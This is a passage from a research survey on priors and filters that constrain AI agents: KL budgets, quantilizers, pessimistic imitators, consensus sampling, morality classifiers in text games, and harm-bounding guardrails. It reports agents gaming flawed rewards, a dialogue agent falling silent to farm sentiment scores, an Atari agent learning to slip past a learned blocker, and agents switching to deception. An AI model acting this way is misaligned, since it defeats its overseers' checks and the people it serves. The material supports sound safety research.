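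Small experiments give mixed support. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) placed agents on a grid with up to four good tiles, each with a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard reinforcement learner spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent collected about as much displayed reward and much more true reward, but its results varied more between runs.

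Carey tested three harder tasks, each with a flawed reward. A simulated hopping robot, for example, earned reward for leaning forward when its designer wanted it to travel. In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximise the flawed reward exploited it, and the quantilizers did better. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, and only at *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car out of a valley and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. One likely reason for the weak results is that these quantilizers were neural networks trained on just the best demonstrations, which left them little data. In pinball, the best 1% of the 380 recorded games is about four games.

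### What a KL budget allows

Most developers of language models have used KL divergence instead. The soft penalty described earlier subtracts it from the reward, while a KL constraint sets a maximum. For a whole episode, with *x* standing for the complete sequence of actions, the constraint is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*x*) log [π(*x*) / π₀(*x*)] ≤ budget

If an agent always behaves exactly as the base policy does when some event of probability *p* occurs, it makes every sequence in that event 1/*p* times likelier, so its divergence from the base policy is log(1/*p*). A budget of 10 nats allows this for any event with a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The agent can therefore always act as the base policy does in its strangest 1 in 22,000 episodes. With 20 nats, the figure is 1 in 485 million.

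A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence from the base policy of log 100, or 4.6 nats. A 4.6-nat limit without the quantilizer's cap on the probability ratio gives much less protection, because it constrains only the average log ratio. The disaster has a base probability of one in a million, but an agent could cause it 38% of the time, copy the base policy otherwise, and stay within the limit. The quantilizer would cause it at most 0.01% of the time.

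Whether an agent would use its budget like this depends on the errors in its reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't help when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In one experiment, a program scored up to 65,536 options, each by its true value plus a random error, and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of 65,536 options gives a divergence of about 10 nats, by the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), where *n* is the number of options. With normally distributed errors, the true value of the chosen option kept rising as the number of options grew. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has an extremely heavy tail, the true value never rose noticeably above zero because the search was finding only large errors.

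Replacing each score with its rank can limit such errors. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) sets a response's reward to the share of the base model's responses that score lower than the response, so the reward never exceeds 1. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, training raises the probability of only the top 23% of responses, compared with the top 5% at 0.01 and the top 1% at 0.001. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also implies that no response becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the base model. With rank-based rewards, a KL penalty therefore gives nearly the same guarantee as a quantilizer with *q* = β.

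Another option is to use a pessimistic reward model, which is trained to give low estimates when it is uncertain. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but a language model trained on a pessimistic reward did better without the penalty. The cautious estimates of harm described in a later section use the same idea.

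### Why closeness to an imitator is not enough

All these limits measure distance from the base policy, which usually imitates people the designer trusts. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed that an agent can stay close to the base policy while its behaviour moves arbitrarily far from that of those people.

Suppose a team of administrators never deletes the backups. Their records can't prove this, so an imitator trained on them gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. The divergence of the administrators from the imitator is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, which makes the imitation excellent by the usual measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it. But the agent's divergence from the administrators is infinite, because it sometimes deletes the backups and they never do. If the agent were allowed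 a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator, it could delete the backups every time.

The problem comes from the direction in which KL divergence is measured. Training the imitator, which serves as the base policy, makes KL(trusted ‖ base) small. This penalises the imitator heavily for ruling out things that people do, but hardly at all for leaving a little probability on things they never do. The constraint on the agent limits KL(agent ‖ base). Even together, these two conditions put no limit on KL(agent ‖ trusted).

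This might not matter if the leftover probability shrank quickly with more data. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator for which it doesn't. The imitator considers every possible computer program that could be producing the human actions. It gives a program of *L* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so that simpler explanations count for more, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Now let *E* be an event that has never happened before. When *E* happens, for any target value *v* below the best achievable, some policy π reaches it at a cost, measured in bits, of

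KL(π ‖ imitator) < *d* + *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v*ξ)

Here *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that computes *x*, *U* is the agent's utility function, and *d* is a constant. *v*ξ is the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far, and the program uses it to check whether its search has found a good enough policy. The bound has no term for the trusted people's actual habits.

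The proof pairs every program with a second one that makes the same predictions until *E* happens, then predicts that the person will pursue *U* as effectively as possible. Writing this switch takes a fixed number of extra bits, Δ, so the second program's weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Because *E* has never happened, both programs fit the past data equally well and the ratio stays the same. When *E* happens, the imitator must therefore assign at least a 2^−Δ probability to the person starting to maximise *U*. An agent that starts maximising *U* at that point incurs a penalty of Δ bits once and almost none afterwards.

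An agent can also imitate the base policy without penalty until something simple and new happens, and then switch to different behaviour. Such events keep occurring. The arrival of the billionth time step, for example, is unprecedented and very easy to describe. More training data makes the simplest unprecedented event more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

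How worrying this is depends on Δ. A budget of 10 nats is only 14.4 bits, too few to encode a planning algorithm, so the theorem doesn't imply disaster under such a tight budget. But a small budget per token can add up. At 0.1 nats per token, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens has 1,000 nats, or about 1,443 bits, which could be enough to encode a short program. The theorem is also a concern only if the highest-scoring behaviour is bad, which it wouldn't be with a perfect utility function.

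Real neural networks may also be less uncertain than the ideal imitator in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports this opposite failure in simulated robots. The networks learned an average action and a spread from expert demonstrations, but in unfamiliar situations the spread shrank almost to zero. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their averages divided by 2σ². If the agent's average action is one unit away from the imitator's, the divergence is 0.5 nats when σ is 1 and 5,000 nats when σ is 0.01. The penalty therefore pulled the agent strongly towards predictions that had no basis in the data.

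Rudner and colleagues fixed this with Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty grows away from the data, and their agents learned much better. The fix has a drawback for safety, because a prior that is uncertain in new situations also constrains the agent least there, which is the weakness the theorem describes. A falsely certain prior still constrains the agent tightly in those situations, but it may hold the agent to the wrong action.

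Total variation distance would be a worse constraint than KL divergence. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.01, an agent can move 1% of its probability from ordinary actions to any others, including an action that the base policy never takes. A finite limit on KL divergence would rule that action out. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the agent's reward become more probable, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one.

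### The teacher who learned to say nothing

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model now several generations old, wrote the student's lines. A separate model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the agent received these scores as reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The base policy was also Mixtral, without further training, so the agent started out simply imitating human text.

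The experiments first used the usual fixed penalty per token for diverging from the trusted policy. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored the penalty, and with a larger penalty it never learned anything. Later experiments therefore set a hard limit on the agent's total divergence over an episode, using limits of 10 and 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the teacher stopped talking. Its empty replies tended to produce empty replies from the student, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Short exchanges also left room for more of them, and the agent even switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more rewards. It used most of its nats in the first few replies, because once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself assigns a higher probability to further empty turns. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of them trying to produce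 silence, but succeeded only some of the time.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model v. 10-nat agent | 84.7% v. 15.3% | 71.0% v. 29.0% |
| Base model v. 20-nat agent | 88.7% v. 11.3% | 96.0% v. 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 82.3% v. 17.7% | 85.7% v. 14.3% |

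More freedom to optimise made the teacher's behaviour worse and simpler. Doubling the episode length without raising the budget halved the divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the amount per token.

They also argue that the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. They didn't measure this, but they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations, the rate that a 10-nat budget covers, has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who worries about being a bother. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. The theorem's policies are simple because they maximise reward, which isn't why silence is simple. The results do support the claim that an agent can, within a small budget,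 push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow.

### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues address the problem by changing the base policy. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the trusted people's behaviour gives it, instead of averaging over all explanations. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

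A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The second model stays, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9. The third goes, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The two remaining models then predict what an administrator would do next:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
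|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Restart the service | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.20 |

An average of the two models would give some probability to deleting the backups, and an optimising agent could increase it. The pessimistic imitator gives deletion zero probability, so an agent with any finite limit on its KL divergence from the imitator can never delete the backups.

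The guarantee holds only if the candidates include the true model of the trusted people. If α is smaller than δ times the true model's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model always stays in the plausible set. While it stays there, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action can't be higher than the true probability, so the agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people. An agent that keeps its divergence from the imitator within the budget therefore keeps its divergence from the people within the same budget. The principle changes from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

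The drawback is that the agent has to ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda showed earlier that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, even over infinitely many steps. Requests must therefore become rare in the long run, but there can still be many. For example, a probability that falls as one over the square root of the number of steps would meet this condition and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

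Nobody can run this imitator, because it would have to weigh every possible program. Even with unlimited computing power, α would have to be tiny. If the shortest program that reproduces the trusted people is 1,000 bits long, α must be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the plausible set would at first be full of absurd models whose predictions conflict about almost everything. The imitator would ask for help nearly all the time until it had seen enough data to discard them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the full set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group includes every explanation that matters.

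### Agreement among several models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar idea in a method that developers can run today. The method combines *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, but it doesn't require knowing which. In each round, the algorithm samples an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average over all *k*. If it accepts nothing in *R* rounds, it gives no answer. With *s* = 1, it uses the lowest probability that any model assigns, as the pessimistic imitator does.

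Suppose an output has probabilities of 0.008 and 0.010 under two safe models and 0.9 under a third, compromised model. With *s* = 2, the algorithm accepts that output 2.9% of the time. In general, the risk of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. As with quantilization, nobody has to define what counts as unsafe.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three sources of images, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image containing the number. It gave no answer to 37% of prompts with one round, but answered all of them with four. This was an easy case because the compromised source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it stand out.

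The main obstacle is that safe models may rarely agree. Two good language models can word the same answer so differently that each assigns the other's text a very low probability, and longer answers make this worse. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap on short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions, so the method would probably suit a tool call with a fixed set of options better than a long program. But the bound covers only one response at a time, and risk can build up over many calls. Kalai and colleagues leave extending it to agents as an open question.

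*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm so that it always answers. If every round fails, the algorithm returns one of the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. That makes a chatbot more useful, but an action filter would lose its chance to stop and ask a person.

### Hand-built controllers and safe fallbacks

In robotics, the trusted policy is often a controller that engineers wrote by hand. Such a controller isn't trained on data, so it has no gaps in training data for an agent to exploit, and engineers can analyse it. However, it may be slow or clumsy. The simplest way to improve it is to add a learned correction to its output. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* describes experiments with this approach but notes that they changed the controller only slightly.

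*Bayesian Controller Fusion* blends the controller with a learned policy according to how certain each is. If both output a normal distribution over actions, multiplying the two distributions gives a new one whose mean is the average of their means, weighted by 1/σ². Suppose the controller would steer straight ahead with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the learned policy would turn 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 20. The robot then turns about 1 degree. If the learned policy's standard deviation falls to 2 degrees as it gains experience, the robot turns about 17. The paper uses this method instead of a KL penalty because the controller then shapes the robot's actual movements during training, whereas a penalty gives only limited protection while the agent is still learning.

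The method assumes that the controller is safe and that the learned policy is uncertain in unfamiliar situations. If the policy's spread collapses in those situations, as it did in the networks that Rudner and colleagues studied, the learned policy will take over from the controller where it has had the least training.

A trusted policy can also protect an agent that doesn't resemble it. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let the agent take any action that leaves a cautious prior policy able to take over safely. Before each action, their system, SOOPER, adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and the prior policy controls everything afterwards. If the sum reaches the safety budget, the prior policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent can take an action with a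 pessimistic future cost of 3 but not one with a future cost of 5.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the prior policy is safe under every plausible model of the environment, that the uncertainty estimates are correct, and that small changes in the situation have limited effects. To teach the agent to avoid situations where the prior policy would take over, they train it in a simulation that ends when it reaches one. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from there.

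They then trained a remote-controlled race car on a real track, where it had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended up with about twice the prior policy's reward and kept to the safety limit throughout. It could take routes that the prior would never choose, which a tight KL budget or a probability threshold like BCQ's would have discouraged or blocked. However, the method needs a measurable safety cost and a model that can predict it several steps ahead, and an agent that sends emails and edits shared files usually has neither.

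## Learning which actions people find acceptable

When nobody can measure how unsafe an action is, a designer can still ask people whether they find it acceptable and fit a prior to their answers. This targets the main weakness of priors based on frequency. In the warehouse example, a threshold on past driving blocked the emergency stop and allowed the shortcut across the walkway. Most people who read a description of the two actions would allow the stop and block the shortcut, and a model trained on their judgements might do the same.

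### A prior from children's stories

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses a text classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip. Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly, so the stories are already labeled as good or bad behavior. The classifier's accuracy was up to 90% on the comic, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text.

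The classifier reads a sentence describing an action and outputs two scores, *L*(norm) for acceptable and *L*(non-norm) for unacceptable. The agent's task policy gives each available action *a* its own score, *L*(*a*), and a higher score means a higher probability. *Policy shaping* adjusts these scores at the moment of choice:

*L*′(*a*) = *L*(*a*) × [*L*(norm) − *L*(non-norm)]

Suppose the task policy gives a score of 2 to both questioning and beating an informant, and the classifier's difference is 1.5 for questioning and 0.5 for beating. The new scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 2 × 0.5 = 1, so questioning becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as beating. The formula fails when scores are negative. An action with a task score of −2 and a difference of −3 gets a new score of 6, so an unacceptable action that the policy had ranked low becomes likely. Later agents avoid this by subtracting a penalty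 instead.

Al Nahian and colleagues compared policy shaping with two agents that multiply the task reward during training, one by *L*(norm) and one by the difference. They built three small worlds in TextWorld, a toolkit for text games:

- In Playground World, a child gets ready for a team game and can help teammates at no cost.
- In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery, and the route that involves beating an informant and shooting the robbers is shorter than the peaceful one.
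- In Clerk World, a post office worker stamps forms and loses the reward for one form each time they help somebody.

Every agent reached the maximum task reward in the first two worlds. In Superhero World, an ordinary agent learned to favour the violent route, the two agents with modified rewards almost always took the peaceful one, and the shaped agent took it more often than not. In Clerk World, only the shaped agent helped people much, and it earned about 40% of the best task score. The two agents with modified rewards probably did not help because their formulas multiply the task reward by a score, and helping earns no task reward.

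In Playground World, about 40% of the shaped agent's actions counted as normative. This number is hard to interpret because the paper counts an action as normative whenever the task doesn't require it and it doesn't ruin the task. Read literally, this definition includes annoying a teammate.

The shaped agent was inconsistent in Superhero World because the classifier misjudged some wordings of the actions. Crowdworkers had written three descriptions of each action, and the game picked one at random each time. On average, shooting the robbers scored 0.324 for acceptable and 0.289 for unacceptable, a wider margin in favor of acceptable than persuading them to surrender (0.309 and 0.294). Avoiding the team meeting also scored better than joining it. The classifier was evidently less accurate on these short descriptions than on stories.

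### Jiminy Cricket and GALAD

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea on 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s. Students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code and labelling the actions that harm or help someone, rating each from 1 to 3 for severity. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2, and trespassing is a 1. An agent's harm score for an episode is the total severity of its harmful acts towards others.

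The team retrained CALM, the text-game agent described earlier, without these 25 games and added a morality model, a small language model that had learned from human judgements of everyday situations. It reads only the command, turned into a sentence such as "I take lamp.", and outputs a score *f*(*a*) for how immoral that is. The agent chooses according to

*Q*′(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ · 1[*f*(*a*) > τ]

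*Q* is again the command's estimated long-run value. The bracket equals 1 if the score is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, and γ is 10. The agent picks commands with probability proportional to exp(*Q*′), so flagging a command makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to unflagged ones, which nearly bans it. But if the model flags every candidate, the penalties cancel out and the agent chooses as if there were no filter.

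The average harm score fell from 3.13 to 1.90, or by 39%, while the share of the game completed hardly changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. (The paper's text puts the reduction at 64%, which is roughly how much higher the unfiltered score is than the filtered one.)

*GALAD*, the agent that Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, builds the moral judgement into the model that proposes commands. The judgement comes from Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters that had learned from 1.7 million statements about what people find acceptable. Running Delphi at every step would have taken too much computing power. The team instead used it to weight the examples that train a command generator a hundredth of its size:

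loss = λ · [1 − *P*(bad | *s*, *a*)] · [−log *P*(*a* | *s*)]

If Delphi gives a 90% probability that a command is bad, the example counts for a tenth as much as a harmless one, so the generator becomes less likely to propose commands of that kind. Nothing checks the commands during the game, so GALAD has a prior but no filter and cannot stop a bad command that the generator proposes.

On the same 25 games, GALAD had a harm score of 1.26, compared with 1.48 for the agent of Hendrycks and colleagues and 2.35 for plain CALM. These scores ignore severity and include harm to the agent's own character. GALAD also completed slightly more of the games, at 3.76%, compared with 3.39% for the Hendrycks agent and 3.48% for CALM. The 25% reduction in harm that the paper claims is per percentage point of progress, while total harm was 15% lower than the Hendrycks agent's. Adding policy shaping to GALAD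 made both harm and completion slightly worse, although that test used a much smaller morality model than Delphi.

### MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan and colleagues, 2023) has 134 text games in which the player chooses actions from a menu. It includes labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, for gains in power, and for harm to other characters' well-being. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that agents trained only for reward achieved the most goals and behaved worst, and that GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically.

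Pan's team gave some agents an "artificial conscience". It uses the same kind of formula as the Jiminy Cricket agent, with separate penalties for immorality, power-seeking and harm to well-being, and it acts while the agent trains. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared it with a method that needs no retraining. They mix the finished agent's probabilities with those of a classifier:

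π(*a*) = (1 − α) · *P*(agent chooses *a*) + α · *P*(classifier chooses *a*)

The results below are averages over 10 of the benchmark's 30 test games. The violation scores are relative to an agent that chooses at random.

| Agent | Share of available points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 |
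| Mixed with classifier, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 |
| Classifier only, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 |

The conscience removed about a third of the violations and lowered the score by 2 percentage points. Mixing in the classifier removed slightly more but lowered the score by 14 points. The totals are a little unfair to the mixed agents, because each of them targeted a single kind of violation. Agents whose classifier targeted only killing had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for agents with the conscience.

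A mixture also cannot fully block an action unless α is 1. If the trained agent gives an action a 90% probability, then at α = 0.5 the action still has at least a 45% probability, however bad its classifier score is.

The classifiers caught most violations but raised many false alarms, as expected when violations are rare. The classifier for killing caught 94% of killings, but its F1 score of 0.203 implies that only about 11% of its flags were correct. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because a false alarm in a game only makes the agent more cautious. For an agent that edits files, each false alarm would block legitimate work.

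Steering an agent away from one kind of harm can push it towards another. Agents that avoided killing tended to deceive more, probably because lying was often the milder option available. The same classifiers can also steer an agent towards harm. When Mujtaba's team reversed the target for an agent with a conscience, the agent's deception score rose from 98 to 162.

### A blocker that imitates a person's vetoes

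A designer can also train a filter on one person's vetoes in the task itself, instead of on general moral data. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) did this with Atari games. A person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours, blocked any catastrophic move and substituted a safe one. An image classifier, the *blocker*, then learned to predict these vetoes and took over from the person permanently. The team set the blocker's threshold low enough to catch every known catastrophe, even if that meant blocking some harmless moves.

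The two overseers, who also co-wrote the paper, never had to define a catastrophe formally. In Pong, they vetoed moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, they vetoed shooting the player's own defensive barriers. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong blocker even worked on an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

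Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was dying on the first level, but dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of that level and earn more points. The first blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The training images contained few similar situations, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no blocker. The team spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames. The final rate was a fiftieth of the rate with no blocker.

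The agent learned to get past the blocker without intending to. It tried many actions at random, and reward reinforced the ones that got through. The same can happen with any learned filter if the agent keeps training while the filter is in place.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The figure was low because a new agent blunders often, and it rises as the agent improves. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophic action only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, the estimate is at least a year of watching.

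A player can also avoid all three catastrophes at the last moment. A veto comes too late if the fatal mistake happened hundreds of frames earlier.

### Penalising an action or blocking it

Hendrycks and colleagues compared their near-ban with a penalty subtracted from the agent's reward after each bad action. They tested each method with the morality model and again with the true labels from the source code.

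| Method | Harm score | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No morality model | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, morality model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Near-ban, morality model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Near-ban, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The near-ban did better in both cases, and far better when the labels were right. Most of the remaining harm in the third row therefore came from the morality model's mistakes. That model scored a random harmful command as more immoral than a random harmless one only 72.5% of the time. Subtracting an amount proportional to the immorality score, without a threshold, did worse on both measures (2.42 and 3.08%), because small errors in the score affected every choice.

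Saunders and colleagues also found that penalties did not completely prevent catastrophes after they removed the blocker, even when the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode of Pong. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone no longer sees examples of it in training, so its network gradually forgets the penalty. In one Pong agent, the probability of a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. Catastrophic moves stopped only when the team turned off both learning and random choice.

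Penalties have an advantage over filters because they can respond to an action's consequences. A filter has to judge "open the valve" before anyone knows what the valve does, but a penalty can be applied after opening it causes a flood. Penalties may also cope better with noisy judgements. In Superhero World, the agents with modified rewards were more consistent than the shaped agent, probably because training averaged out the classifier's errors over many attempts. A designer can use both methods in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm.

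### Whose norms, and how much context

The comic strip reflects what one Western society expected of children at the time. Al Nahian and colleagues warn against using their classifier in real settings. Ammanabrolu and colleagues say Delphi's data, the games and the labels lean heavily towards Western norms.

Even within one culture, people agree less than annotators' labels suggest. When Hendrycks and colleagues had two annotators label the same 42 scenes, the two agreed on the broad category every time. Ammanabrolu's team showed crowdworkers 210 labelled scenes, each with the 15 turns that led up to it. The workers agreed with the original label on whether the act was good or bad only 67% of the time, and matched its full details 24% of the time. They could take the context into account, but the annotators had followed a shared rubric that ignores circumstances, under which breaking into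 a house is always bad.

Classifiers have the same difficulty with context. The Jiminy Cricket model cannot determine from "I take lamp." whose lamp it is. Delphi also received the last two scene descriptions, and the MACHIAVELLI classifiers received the whole scene. More context doesn't remove the dependence on familiar material. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a recent learned judge on pairs of MACHIAVELLI choices, and the judge's AUROC fell by 0.067 on unseen games. The paper attributes the limit on the judge's performance partly to the benchmark's labels and partly to a bias towards options in a particular position.

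Moral acceptability is also often the wrong test for an agent that uses tools. "I delete the old branches" sounds like harmless tidying, but you can only tell whether it is authorised from the user's request. The reviewers in coding products, covered later, therefore read that request too.

### When the task requires a normally bad act

Some tasks can't be finished without doing something that is usually wrong. In the Jiminy Cricket games, 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert walkthroughs are labeled immoral. The walkthroughs include few unnecessary bad acts, yet following them from the beginning results in an average harm score of 22.8. A strict ban on actions labeled immoral would make many of these games impossible to complete.

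The agents of 2021 and 2022 finished less than 4% of the games, so they seldom reached the puzzles that require theft or violence. Their results show that a ban barely hurts the performance of an agent that plays poorly, but they are poor evidence of how it would affect a more capable agent.

Language models now get much further. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested them on the same 25 games, with the same moral labels but no morality filter. Each model had up to 500 steps, and in one version of the test it could read the games' official hint booklets. *TextQuests* measures progress as the share of essential milestones reached, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

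| Model | Progress, with hints | Harm, with hints | Progress, no hints | Harm, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 21.8 | 37.8% | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.0% | 22.1 | 33.9% | 19.1 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 31.4 | 31.2% | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 25.6 | 23.2% | 15.9 |
| o3 | 60.4% | 17.2 | 30.9% | 18.7 |

Newer models have since replaced all five. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, includes MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm score in a risk index of six tests. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was then the safest model on the index, with an average score of 33.6 (lower is safer). That average also covers unrelated behaviour such as overconfidence, so it doesn't show how the model acts in the games.

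If the two papers count the same acts, GPT-5 with hints did about as much harm as the expert walkthroughs while getting 70% of the way through the games, so much of its harm may be necessary to progress in them. Grok 4's harm is harder to explain this way, because it made almost the same progress as o3 with hints but did nearly twice as much harm. A useful filter would block the harmful acts that o3 did not need and allow those that every successful player needs. None of the models in this section could do that reliably, because they judge an action by its description or setting and are not told the goal it serves.

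## Bounding the probability that an action causes harm

A filter can also judge an action by its likely consequences, but several theories of how the world works may fit the evidence and disagree about what the action will do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail (its term for an action filter) that blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high under a plausible but cautious theory. The prior in this method covers theories of the world instead of actions, so the filter can allow a rare action and block a common one.

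### The cautious theory

A theory τ assigns probabilities to observations, and it also gives every action in every situation a probability of harm. Harm is a yes-or-no event, written *H*. The guardrail starts with a prior weight for each theory and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive:

P(τ | data) ∝ P(τ) · P(data | τ)

The updated weights are the posterior. Estimating harm by averaging the theories' harm probabilities, weighted by the posterior, can hide a real danger. Bengio and colleagues compare this average to a committee vote in which one unknown member has the correct theory and may be outvoted. Always using the most alarming member's estimate would be safe, but then any member with an absurd theory could veto every action.

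Their compromise is to consider only plausible theories, using the test that the pessimistic imitator applies to models of human behaviour. With the theories ranked by posterior weight, largest first, the *n*th one passes if

*w*ₙ ≥ α · (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The theories that pass form the plausible set. The guardrail takes the highest harm probability in this set and blocks the action if it exceeds a threshold *C*.

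Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old database, and three theories fit what it has seen.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | In the plausible set if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the database | 0.70 | 0.01 | Always |
| Some old reports may use it | 0.25 | 0.2 | α ≤ 0.263 |
| A live customer service uses it | 0.05 | 0.9 | α ≤ 0.05 |

The average probability of harm is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.10. The cautious estimate is 0.9 if α is at most 0.05, and 0.2 if α is between 0.05 and 0.263. Above 0.263, only the first theory remains and the estimate drops to 0.01, well below the average. With a threshold of 0.15, a guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion, while one that used the cautious estimate would block it for any α up to 0.263.

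### Guarantees for independent and dependent data

Bengio and colleagues proved one bound for independent data, where every observation is a separate draw from the same fixed distribution. For this case they use a simpler rule, which picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. In the example, the products are 0.007, 0.050 and 0.045, so the rule picks the second theory and estimates the harm at 0.2. Once there are enough data,

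P(*H* | *x*, τ\*) ≤ P(*H* | *x*, τ̃)

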